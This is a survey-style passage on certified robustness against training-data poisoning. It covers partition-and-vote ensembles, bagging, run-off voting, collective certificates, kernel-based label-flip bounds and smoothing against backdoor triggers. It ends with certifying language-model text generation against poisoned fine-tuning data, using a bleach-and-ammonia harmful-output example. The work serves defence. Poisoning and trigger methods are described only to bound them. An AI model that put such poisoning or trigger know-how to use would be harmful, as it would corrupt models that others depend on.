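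The privacy approach has become more like randomised smoothing. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that earlier privacy-based certificates described an algorithm's privacy too coarsely, which made their guarantees weaker than necessary. It instead uses the algorithm's whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. The profile contains the same information as the exact calculation in randomised smoothing.

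The paper applies this to DP-SGD, a common private training method that limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise to the total. Certifying additions and removals separately gives stronger guarantees than treating them as the same kind of change. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they do not show how well the method would work for large language models.

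## How does a vote among separately trained models certify a prediction?

Suppose a developer splits a training set into 50 parts, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the label with the most votes. A poisoned example lies in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If "cat" leads "dog" by 18 votes, a few poisoned examples cannot change the result, whatever they contain.

Levine and Feizi used this idea to build a certified defence called Deep Partition Aggregation. Unlike label smoothing, it also covers added, deleted and altered examples, and its models can be ordinary neural networks.

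### Splitting the data

The defence has four steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a whole number calculated from the example's content.
2. Divide the hash by k, the number of shards. The remainder determines which shard the example goes into.
3. Train one base model on each shard.
4. To classify an input, count the base models' answers and return the most common label. If two labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

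For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With 50 shards, an image whose pixel values add up to 100,007 goes into shard 7.

Assigning each example to a shard by a hash of its own content ensures that changes to other examples cannot move it. If the examples were dealt out in turn instead, an attacker who deleted the first one would shift every later example into a different shard, so a single deletion could change all 50 models. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, prove a more general version, in which the hash may also use any data that the attacker cannot alter.

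All copies of an example have the same hash, so they go into the same shard. An attack that repeats two distinct examples thousands of times, as some attacks that defeated outlier removal did, can therefore affect at most two models.

The proof also requires identical shards to produce identical models. Neural network training normally involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different results. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each shard before training and fix the random seed, the number used to generate those choices. Each shard has its own seed, which makes the base models less likely to make the same errors.

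Information can also leak between shards through preprocessing. The training code that Levine and Feizi adapted rescaled images with statistics from the whole training set, even when training a model on a single shard. One poisoned image could then have affected every model, so they calculated the statistics separately for each shard.

### The proof

Suppose an attacker makes a total of r insertions and deletions. Each one changes one shard, so at least k − r of the k shards stay the same, and so do the models trained on them. In the worst case, the other r models all switch from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses r votes and the runner-up gains r, so the gap between them shrinks by 2r.

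The prediction therefore stays the same as long as r is at most

⌊(v − w − t)/2⌋,

where v is the number of votes for the winner and w the number for another label. The tie-break term t is 1 if the other label would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The certified radius is the smallest value of this formula over all the other labels.

With 50 shards, suppose 30 models answer "cat", 12 answer "dog" and the remaining eight are split among other labels. Switching nine votes from "cat" to "dog" produces a tie at 21 votes each. If "cat" comes first in the list of labels, it wins the tie and the certified radius is 9. If "dog" comes first, the formula gives 17/2, which rounds down to 8.

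Replacing an image counts as two changes, so the certificate covers four replacements in either case. Flipping a label can change only one vote, because the hash ignores labels and the image stays in its shard. The certificate therefore covers nine label flips, or eight if "dog" wins ties.

The proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash, the seeds and the training method, and chooses which shards to poison. It makes no assumptions about where the data come from or how the base models learn.

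### Results from 2020

Levine and Feizi tested the defence on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small photographs, and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. The median radius in the table is the attack size, counted in insertions and deletions, at which half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Training set | Shards | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Share of training set |
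|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 0.010% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None | – |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 0.051% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 0.010% |

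Voting makes up for much of the base models' weakness. With 3,000 shards, each MNIST model learns from about 20 images and is wrong half the time. The vote is still right 93% of the time, because the correct answers all go to one digit while the wrong ones are spread over the other nine.

More shards allow a larger radius but leave less data for each model. On MNIST, increasing the number of shards from 1,200 to 3,000 raises the median radius from 448 to 509. Photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, so on CIFAR-10, increasing the number from 50 to 250 lowers the median radius from 9 to 5. With 1,000 shards, the vote is wrong more than half the time, so there is no median radius.

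Training is fairly quick because each model sees so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about a minute and a half each, or 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. Each prediction takes more compute than it would with a single model, since every input has to go through all k models.

These were the first pointwise certificates against arbitrary insertions and deletions. Gosch and colleagues still describe splitting and voting as the state of the art for certifying image classifiers against poisoning.

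### If only the labels can be false

Levine and Feizi designed a variant for attackers who can change labels but not images. Because the defender can trust the images, every base model may learn from all of them, but it uses only the labels in its own shard. A shared network first learns useful features from the unlabelled images, and each base model then learns which features go with which label.

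The variant also sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the shards in turn, which makes the shards equal in size. This would be unsafe if the attacker could add or delete images, but flipping labels does not change the order.

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, the accuracy of a base model rises from 23% to 76% with the same 50 labels. The vote is 89% accurate, and its median radius is 392 label flips, or 0.78% of the training set. Label smoothing reached 175 flips on the same data. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, the median radius is 645 flips, or 1.1%, and the accuracy is 93.90%.

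The most extreme test used only handwritten 1s and 7s and gave each of the 13,007 training images its own shard. Levine and Feizi first split the images into two clusters without using the labels. Each base model has one labelled image. If its label is "7", the model answers "7" for any input in the same cluster and "1" for any input in the other.

The vote is 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction withstands 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Label smoothing's certified accuracy was below 70% at 2,000 flips. This much robustness is possible because the task is unusually simple. The images fall into two groups without the help of labels, which are needed only to show which group is which.

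### Certified bagging

At about the same time, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) certified bagging, an older way of combining models, in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Bagging trains each base model on a random subsample of s examples drawn from the data with replacement, so an example can appear in several subsamples, or more than once in the same one. The combined classifier returns the label that a model trained this way is most likely to choose.

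If an attacker alters r of the n training examples, a subsample of s examples contains none of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. Any subsample that does contain one might produce a model that switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The prediction therefore stays the same if the chance that a subsample contains an altered example is less than half the gap between the two labels' probabilities. This is the same limit as before, with probabilities in place of vote counts.

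If each model trains on a subsample of 100 of MNIST's 60,000 images, and the top two labels have probabilities of 90% and 5%, the certified radius is 331 altered images. It rises to 1,127 if the attacker can only delete images, because deletions can remove subsamples that favoured the winner but cannot create new ones that favour the runner-up. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about how the base models learn.

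Nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and estimate the probabilities from their votes. This leaves a chance of up to 0.1% that at least one of the 10,000 test images has a wrong certificate, but training does not have to be deterministic. With subsamples of 100 images, the method correctly classified 91.1% of the MNIST test images and certified those predictions against 100 poisoned examples, or 0.17% of the training set.

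An altered example counts as one change in bagging and as two in Deep Partition Aggregation, so the published radii are not directly comparable. Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates for Deep Partition Aggregation than for bagging on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

They also calculate how much a defender loses by using separate shards instead of random subsets. Suppose each model gets 50 of 60,000 labels and an attacker flips 200. The flips reach 15.4% of models on average with random subsets, and 16.7% with separate shards if the attacker puts every flip in a different shard. The difference is small, and separate shards avoid the estimation error of random sampling. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, later used a hash to choose the subsamples in bagging too, which limits how many models one poisoned example can reach.

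### The breakdown point of a vote

A unanimous vote gives the largest radius, about k/2. Like the median, a vote fails when about half of its inputs are false. But the inputs here are models, and one poisoned example may be enough to corrupt a model. An attacker therefore needs to poison only about k/2 of the n training examples, so the tolerated share of the data is at most k/(2n).

This limit, which a unanimous vote would reach, is 600 of 60,000 images (1%) for MNIST with 1,200 shards and 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) for CIFAR-10 with 50 shards. The median radii are 448 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10, or 75% and 36% of their limits. All these figures count insertions and deletions. Replacing an image counts as one of each, so an attacker who replaces images reaches the limit with half as many.

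Median-of-means has the same limit. With k separate groups, its breakdown point is ⌊k/2⌋/n, according to *K-bMOM*.

The parallel also holds for bagging. *K-bMOM* also considers groups of s values drawn at random with replacement, and its breakdown point approaches 1 − 2^(−1/s), or about 0.69/s, as the number of groups grows. The bagging certificate has the same limit when all the models agree. Disjoint groups of the same size tolerate only 0.5/s, because an attacker can put each false value in a different group. In random groups, some false values land in the same group, where one would have been enough to corrupt it.

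For separate shards of equal size, the limit k/(2n) is one divided by twice the number of examples in a shard. Tolerating poisoning of 1% of the data therefore requires shards of at most 50 examples, and tolerating 0.1% requires shards of at most 500. How much poisoning a defender can tolerate depends on how few examples are enough to train a useful model. In the test with 1s and 7s, one example was enough, which raises the limit to one half, the breakdown point of the median.

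For some data, even a modest number of shards is too many. Gosch and colleagues study Cora-ML, a network of papers linked by citations, where the task is to classify each paper into one of seven classes. Dividing the labels among 281 shards leaves an average of four per shard. With just 80 shards, accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels.

If the attacker can add or remove citations instead, the defender has to split the citations into shards, and beyond 50 shards hardly any papers within a shard are still connected. Gosch and colleagues improve the results by having each base model predict missing labels and links and then train on its own predictions. This does not weaken the certificate, because these predictions never depend on the poisonable data in other shards.

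The limit of k/(2n) assumes that a single poisoned example can make a model give any answer, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory of infinitely wide neural networks to calculate how many label flips each base model withstands. In one test on CIFAR-10 with 10 shards, this method certified a median of 219 flips, where vote counting alone could certify at most five. With 1,000 shards the median was 173, so more shards are not always better.

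### Taking the median of predictions

A vote cannot combine models that predict numbers, such as house prices, because two models rarely give exactly the same answer. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd keep the separate shards but return the median of the base models' predictions. The certificate guarantees that this median stays within a range chosen in advance.

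Suppose five models predict temperatures of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 °C, so the median is 4, and someone needs to know that an attacker cannot push the median above 5.4. The median stays at or below 5.4 as long as at least three of the five predictions do. Four currently do, so the bound holds if the attacker corrupts any one model, but corrupting two can break it. Replacing the 2 with a huge number raises the median to 5, and replacing the 3 as well raises it to 6.

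In general, with an odd number T of models, the certified radius is the number of predictions at or below the threshold minus ⌈T/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the range also has a lower end, the defender repeats the calculation with the predictions at or above it and takes the smaller radius. A narrower range is certified against less poisoning. A range of 2.6 to 5.4 °C again gives a radius of 1, while 3.5 to 4.5 °C gives 0.

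A vote between two labels is a median. Suppose 51 spam filters each vote 1 for "spam" or 0 for "legitimate". If 40 vote 1 and 11 vote 0, the median is 1, which is also the majority's answer. The median formula gives a radius of 40 − 26 = 14. The vote formula gives half of the 29-vote gap, rounded down, which is also 14. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the two certificates always agree when there are two classes.

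They also apply the median to nearest-neighbour prediction, which needs no shards. To estimate a house's price, the method finds a fixed number of similar houses in the training data and returns their median price. An inserted example can replace only one of these neighbours, so the same formula applies, with neighbours in place of models.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested both approaches on about 2,600 house sales from Ames, Iowa, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 15% of the true price. The nearest-neighbour method certified 30% of predictions against changes to 4% of the training data. The best ensemble certified half of the predictions at 1%, but it used overlapping training sets and a finer analysis that covers only deletions. Across all their data sets, the ensembles certified more predictions against small attacks, while the nearest-neighbour method usually tolerated much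 larger attacks on the few predictions it could certify.

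## Can better sharding, voting or analysis certify more?

Better sharding, voting and analysis can all certify more, usually by a few percentage points and occasionally by much more. The basic vote certificate is more conservative than it needs to be. It assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the winning label to the runner-up, that one poisoned example can make a model give any answer, and that the attacker can use a different poisoned data set for each test input. It also ignores how the remaining models rank the top two labels.

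### Overlapping training sets

Wang and colleagues limit the damage from each poisoned example with a method called Finite Aggregation, in which every example helps to train several models out of a larger number. The defender chooses two numbers, k and d, and then follows three steps:

1. Split the training set into kd small pieces with a hash.
2. Copy each piece into d of kd training sets, following a fixed pattern.
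3. Train one model on each training set and let all kd models vote.

Each training set holds d of the kd pieces, so every model learns from 1/k of the data, as it would with k separate shards. A poisoned example also reaches the same share of the models as before. But it now reaches d models instead of one, and these will rarely all have voted for the winner.

Suppose six models trained on separate shards cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote. Cat and dog then tie with two votes each, and dog wins if it comes first in the list of labels.

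Finite Aggregation with k = 6 and d = 2 trains 12 models. Suppose they vote in the same proportions, with six votes for cat and two for each of the others, and that each piece goes to two neighbouring models, which never both vote for cat. A poisoned example can then turn at most one cat vote and one other vote into dog votes, and cat still wins five to four.

To certify a prediction against a particular rival label, the defender calculates the most that each piece could reduce the winner's lead. Among the d models that use the piece, each vote for the winner adds 2 to the piece's total, each vote for a third label adds 1, and each vote for the rival adds 0. For an attack of r insertions and deletions, the defender adds up the r largest totals. The prediction is safe if the sum is no more than the winner's lead, or less than the lead if the rival would win a tie. If two pieces share a model,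 the sum counts that model twice, so the bound is conservative.

With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains in Wang and colleagues' tests were 3.1 points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same because each model still trained on as much data as before.

Against 20 changes, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.6 points. With 50 separate shards, withstanding 20 changes takes a lead of at least 40 votes, so nearly every model must vote for the winner. A change to almost any piece can then do its full damage, so overlapping the training sets helps very little.

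The drawback is the extra computation. With k = 50 and d = 32, the defender trains 1,600 models instead of 50 and has to run all of them for every prediction.

As d grows, Finite Aggregation approaches a form of random sampling in which each example enters each training set with probability 1/k. Bagging can only estimate the vote over such random training sets, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that these chances add up as a deployed system makes more predictions. Finite Aggregation avoids this error because it counts the votes of a fixed set of models.

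### A second round of voting

In a plain vote, models that choose neither of the two leading labels don't affect the gap between them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the top two labels. Classifiers normally score every label and return the one with the highest score, so the defender only has to compare each model's scores for those two.

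Suppose three of seven models vote for "cat", two for "dog" and two for "deer", and ties go to cat first and then to dog. In a plain vote, one poisoned example can change a cat vote to a dog vote, and dog then wins with three votes to two each for the others. In a run-off between cat and dog, each deer model's vote goes to whichever of the two it scores higher. If both score cat higher, cat wins by five to two, and changing one model only narrows this to four to three.

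The attacker could also try to eliminate cat in the first round by raising both dog and deer above it. Or, if deer is a stronger opponent than dog, the attacker could try to get deer into the run-off instead, which may require taking votes from dog. Neither works here with one changed model, as long as the dog models score cat above deer. The certified radius is therefore 1, compared with 0 for the plain vote.

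In general, the certificate is a lower bound on the number of changes the attacker's easiest option requires. The hardest part to calculate is how many changes it takes to knock the winner out, because each vote moved from the winner to one of two rivals narrows the gap to that rival by two and to the other by only one. Rezaei and colleagues find the sequence with the fewest changes using dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller gaps.

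The run-off raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST, 4.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on traffic signs when added to Deep Partition Aggregation. It raised accuracy on the same datasets by up to 4.8, 4.7 and 3.5 points when added to Finite Aggregation. Accuracy without an attack may drop slightly, because some models have to choose between two labels that both received low scores from them.

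The paper also reports much larger gains of 12 to 27 points, but these are measured against Finite Aggregation and come from combining the run-off with a second change. That change is to train several models on each shard with different random seeds and average their scores. Each shard still has one vote, but the vote depends less on chance. The table shows what each change contributes on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

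| Method | Models trained | Certified accuracy, 10 changes | Certified accuracy, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Plain vote with run-off | 50 | 49.1% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| 16 models per shard | 800 | 50.9% | 26.0% |
| 16 models per shard with run-off | 800 | 52.7% | 27.5% |
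| 32 models per shard | 1,600 | 60.9% | 47.0% |
| 32 models per shard with run-off | 1,600 | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The 27-point gain is the difference between 19.9% and 47.6%, and the run-off accounts for less than one point of it. Going from 16 to 32 models per shard adds 21 points here, which is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Doubling the number of models per shard added less than one point on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10 with 250 shards. Outside this case, the largest gain over Finite Aggregation was 13.8 points.

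The run-off alone is still worth using, since it needs no extra training. With 250 shards on CIFAR-10, Rezaei and colleagues trained the models for a run-off in about 3 hours on one graphics processor, while the models for Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours. The run-off also certified more predictions than Finite Aggregation against attacks of 20 or more changes.

### One attack on many inputs

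A separate certificate for each input considers the worst attack on that input. But the defender trains only once, so the attacker must use the same poisoned data set against every input, and the worst attack on one input may not affect another.

Suppose five spam filters, each trained on its own shard, classify three messages. Each message gets its label by three votes to two, and the attacker can poison one shard.

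| Message | Filters that voted for the winning label |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | 1, 4 and 5 |
| C | 2, 3 and 4 |

The attacker can change any one of these answers by poisoning a filter that voted for the winner, so no message has a certificate. But no filter can change all three. Poisoning filter 1 changes A and B, filters 2 and 3 change A and C, filter 4 changes B and C, and filter 5 changes only B, so at least one answer always stays the same. If all three were correct before the attack, accuracy can't fall below one third, whereas adding up the separate certificates wouldn't guarantee any accuracy above zero.

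With many shards, the defender cannot try every attack, because there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten shards out of 50. Chen and colleagues instead write the problem as an integer program. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of the variables cannot exceed the attack budget. Any model trained on an altered example may vote in the most damaging way on every input. The program finds the largest number of predictions that can change at once. A defender who knows only the training sets and the votes cannot get a better bound.

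This program is NP-hard, so Chen and colleagues also divide the test inputs into small groups and solve each group separately. The guarantee still holds when the results are added up, because the sum allows the attacker a different data set for each group and so can only overstate the damage. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of test inputs. Larger groups give stronger guarantees but take longer to solve, and groups of one are the same as certifying each input separately.

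Their method works for bagging as well as for separate shards. Their hash-based version of bagging uses several hash functions, each of which divides the data into shards differently. With three hash functions and 50 shards from each, there are 150 models, and an inserted example reaches at most three of them.

A joint bound improves less on separate bounds when Finite Aggregation is used. In Wang and colleagues' test with a single insertion or deletion on CIFAR-10, its overlapping training sets, with d = 32, reduced the gap between the joint and separate bounds from 0.94 points to 0.42.

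A collective certificate guarantees that a poisoning attack will leave at least a certain number of predictions unchanged, but it does not identify which ones. Like other limits on overall error, it therefore does not protect any particular person.

### Looking inside the models

Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop the assumption that one poisoned example controls a whole model. For each model and label, their method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many training labels an attacker would have to flip to make the model predict that label.

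Suppose four of five spam filters classify a message as legitimate and one classifies it as spam. An attacker has to change two votes to reverse the majority. If one flipped label were enough to change a filter's vote, the certified radius would be 1. Now suppose that changing the four filters' votes would take 3, 8, 12 and 20 flips. The attacker then needs at least 3 + 8 = 11 flips, so the certified radius is 10.

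With more than two labels, the attacker can also move votes to a third label, and finding the fewest flips that close the gap becomes a knapsack problem. For each model, the attacker picks one option, which requires a certain number of flips and gains a certain number of votes. The problem takes polynomial time here because the gap can't exceed the number of models.

The number of label flips needed to change an answer is hard to calculate for ordinary neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that a network behaves more and more like a simpler model, called a kernel method, as its layers become wider. In the versions they use, each training label adds a fixed amount to the score for a test input, as in the linear classifier that Rosenfeld and colleagues used for label smoothing. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the best attack always starts with the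 largest contribution. Suppose five labels add 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, for a score of 10, and the answer changes when the score falls below zero. Flipping the label worth 4 lowers the score to 2, and flipping one worth 3 as well lowers it to −4, so the attack needs two flips.

For two classes, the method gives the exact value. For more classes, it gives upper and lower bounds, which were nearly equal in the experiments.

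On MNIST, as on CIFAR-10, a few large shards certified more than many small ones. The median certificate on MNIST was 356 label flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. In both tests, the base models were strongly regularised, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels and so how much any single label matters. Fewer shards are better only if each model is already robust to flips. With weak regularisation, a few flips could change even a model trained on a large shard, and the median on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to the number of shards.

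Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data. In their tests, these models had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind. When distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, a single model had nearly 80% certified accuracy at an attack size where the best ensemble had none. On CIFAR-10, a single model had some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 label flips (2% of the labels), while a plain vote among 1,000 shards can certify at most 500.

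But comparing models of the same kind does not show which defence is best overall. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's networks certified a median of 392 label flips with 1,000 shards and plain vote counting. EnsembleCert certified a median of only 219 with 10 shards, even though its median excludes misclassified images and Levine and Feizi's counts them as failures.

The certificates cover only flipped labels, so they don't protect against an attacker who adds even one new example. They are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, the output can differ from the kernel method's by an amount of order (ln w)/√w. The CIFAR-10 model had only one hidden layer and no non-linear step, and it used features that another network had learned without labels. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took between 5 seconds and almost 2 minutes, depending on the number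 of shards.

### Bounding the whole training run

Certified gradient training covers more kinds of attack and works on a single model. It leaves the model and the training algorithm unchanged and tracks a range for each parameter that is wide enough to contain any value an attack within the budget could produce.

At each training step, the method bounds the gradients that the clean examples could have anywhere in the current ranges. It then adds the largest effect the poisoned examples could have and widens the ranges to include every possible update. After the last step, it calculates each label's lowest and highest possible scores for a test input. If one label's lowest score is above every other label's highest, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

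The computed ranges tend to grow even when the true ranges shrink. Suppose poisoning could have left a parameter anywhere between 0 and 1, the parameter's gradient equals its value, and each training step subtracts a tenth of the gradient. Every possible value then shrinks by a tenth, so the true range after one step is 0 to 0.9.

A simple calculation that bounds the parameter and the gradient separately must allow for a parameter of 0 with a gradient of 1, although the two cannot occur together, so its range after one step is −0.1 to 1. After ten steps, even without any further poisoning, its range is 2.6 wide, while the true range is 0.35 wide. A real network has many parameters that influence each other, and training may take thousands of steps.

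Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the gradient bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that tests so far have used only small, fully connected networks. They propose a competing method, so their assessment is not neutral. In their comparison, they trained a single linear layer on CIFAR-10 features for two passes through the data, and the gradient bounds certified far less than their method did for a similar model.

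The two approaches can also work together. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the gradient bounds to find how many flipped labels each model in an ensemble of ordinary finite networks was certified to withstand, raising the number until the certificate failed. This method certified substantially more predictions than plain vote counting, but it took so much computation that they tried it only on CIFAR-10 with a few shards.

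### Certificates for inputs with a trigger

A vote certificate for a clean input, such as a stop sign, does not cover the same input with a trigger, such as a yellow square on the sign. A separate certificate for the triggered input would not guarantee that both inputs get the same answer, and the defender doesn't know what the trigger will look like.

Rose and Oprea defend against both the poisoned training set and the trigger by smoothing over the training data and the test input. They train each model on a random, noisy sample of the training set, add noise to the test input, and return the label with the highest average probability over all random draws.

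Two earlier defences fit the same description. RAB (2023) keeps the whole training set and adds normally distributed noise to the inputs. BagFlip (2022) draws samples as in bagging and randomly changes individual input values and labels.

Noise protects against a trigger if the trigger is small compared with the noise. Suppose a defender keeps every training example and adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. An attacker adds a trigger to m training images and the test image, which moves each image by a distance of σ/2, and leaves the labels unchanged. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total distance is √(m + 1) × σ/2. If the winning label has a probability of 99%, the prediction is safe for total distances up to 2.33σ, so the certificate covers up to 20 poisoned training images.

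However, a distance of σ/2 is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the trigger can change one value by 0.25, or 25 values by 0.05 each. A bright sticker is far outside the guarantee. More noise would allow a larger trigger but make the images harder to classify. An attacker who also changes labels would get past this defence, so the full method adds noise to the labels too.

Sampling helps because most samples contain few poisoned examples. If each model trains on 100 draws from 50,000 images and 100 of the images are poisoned, about 82% of the samples contain no poisoned image, 16% contain one and 2% contain more. The proof can group the samples by how many poisoned images they contain, bound the attacker's influence in each group, and average the results.

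Earlier proofs needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attack. Rose and Oprea avoid this with f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ, which includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the formula for label smoothing. The defender bounds the divergence that each type of change can cause and combines the bounds by standard rules. The defender then solves a small optimisation problem to check whether any distribution within those bounds could put another label ahead.

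A defender who allows for a larger trigger can certify robustness to fewer poisoned training examples. Certified gradient training can also cover triggers, by bounding the scores over every allowed change to the test input and every reachable parameter value.

| Method | Attack covered | Guarantee | Training cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation | Insertions and deletions | One prediction stays the same | d times as many models | Up to 38,400 models on MNIST's 60,000 images |
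| Run-off | Insertions and deletions | One prediction stays the same | None beyond the ensemble | Up to 19,200 models on MNIST |
| Collective certificate | Insertions, deletions and replacements | Number of predictions that stay the same | None beyond the ensemble, but a hard optimisation problem | Four data sets |
| EnsembleCert | Flipped labels | One prediction stays the same | As few as 10 models, or a single one | MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with infinitely wide networks |
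| Certified gradient training | Changed inputs and labels, and triggers | Limits on parameters, scores and predictions | One model, with bounds at every step | Small, fully connected networks |
| Smoothing with f-divergences | Replaced examples and small triggers | One prediction stays the same with and without the trigger | Many models trained on noisy samples | Bagging with normal, Laplace and uniform noise |

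## Can generated text be certified against poisoned training data?

Generated text can be certified against poisoned training data, but so far only in short stretches, against small changes to the fine-tuning data, and when the defender trusts the pretrained model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the vote among separately trained models to language models. The models vote on the next token of an answer instead of on a label.

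### Why a classifier's certificate does not carry over

A language model generates one token at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Suppose the models vote on the tenth token of an answer and one candidate wins by a wide margin. That margin protects the result only while the first nine tokens stay the same. If an attacker changes the third token, every model, including those trained on clean data, has a different text to continue, so the original votes for the tenth token no longer apply.

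Voting on complete answers would avoid this problem, but there are too many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token answers has 470 digits. Two models rarely write the same long answer, so no answer would lead by many votes.

A changed answer may also be just as good as the original. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of advice on cleaning a kitchen counter. It makes no difference whether the advice begins with "You" or "To", but it matters a great deal whether it recommends mixing bleach with water or with ammonia. In a chemical procedure, on the other hand, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 could be serious. They therefore define two guarantees:

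- An answer is stable against k changes if no training set within a symmetric difference of k from the one at hand would change any of its tokens.
- An answer is valid against k changes if no such training set would make the models produce an output from a harmful set, which the defender specifies in advance.

A stable answer can still be harmful, because the models may already recommend ammonia. Poisoning can also change a valid answer into one that is useless, or harmful but missing from the defender's list. Each wording needs its own certificate, because "combine ammonia and bleach" and "mix bleach with ammonia" are different strings.

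### How many votes a harmful token needs

The defender can certify stability by applying Levine and Feizi's vote certificate to each token. Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation to certify validity. It calculates how many models an attacker must corrupt to make one chosen token win. The method keeps the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote.

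Suppose 20 models vote on the word after "mix bleach with". Eleven choose "water", six choose "warm", two choose "ammonia" and one chooses "cold". If an attacker moves two votes from "water" to "warm", "water" still wins by nine to eight. Moving a third vote would make "warm" win, so the choice of "water" is stable against two corrupted models.

An attacker who wants "ammonia" to win must give it more votes than both "water" and "warm". Moving r votes to "ammonia" raises its total from 2 to 2 + r. The attack works only if taking r or fewer votes from the rivals is enough to leave each of them below that total.

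| Votes moved | Votes for "ammonia" | Votes "water" must lose | Votes "warm" must lose | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | Yes |

The attacker must corrupt five models to change the answer, so the answer is certified against four. This is true even if "ammonia" wins ties, because moving four votes leaves "water" with seven, and a fifth is needed to bring it down to six.

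In general, if the target t has v_t votes and each rival c has v_c, the attacker needs the smallest r for which

Σ max(0, v_c − (v_t + r − 1)) ≤ r,

where the sum runs over all the rivals. A rival that loses ties to the target only has to come down to v_t + r. The left side falls as r grows and the right side rises, so a defender can simply try r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the harmful set contains several tokens, the defender does this for each and takes the smallest result.

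Ghitu and Wicker compute the number with a shortcut in which the attacker lowers the leader to the level of the second token, then lowers both to the third, and so on until the target overtakes them. The idea is right, but the formula printed at the end of their algorithm gives 7 in this example if the vote counts are numbered from one, and 4 if they are numbered from zero, when the correct number is 5. The target, "ammonia", ends up with 7 votes, so the formula seems to return its final total instead of the number of votes moved. A defender who relied on the 7 would believe that the answer withstands six corrupted models, when five are enough to change it.

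The error is worst when the target is already winning. If 18 of the 20 models vote for the harmful token, the attacker doesn't need to corrupt any, but the reading that gives 7 above gives 18. When the target has no votes and there is a single strong rival, the formula is right to within one. The code behind the experiments may well be correct, but the paper alone does not show whether it is.

### From one token to an answer

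A defender can certify a sequence of tokens one at a time. Suppose the models write "2.3g" as four tokens, which withstand up to 9, 7, 3 and 8 corrupted models respectively. If the attacker corrupts three models, the first token cannot change. The models then choose the second token in the same context as before, so it cannot change either, and the same reasoning applies to the third and fourth. If the attacker corrupts four, the third token may change, and the last token's radius of 8 would then no longer apply, because it holds only when the token before it is "3". The certified radius of the whole amount is therefore 3, the smallest of the four.

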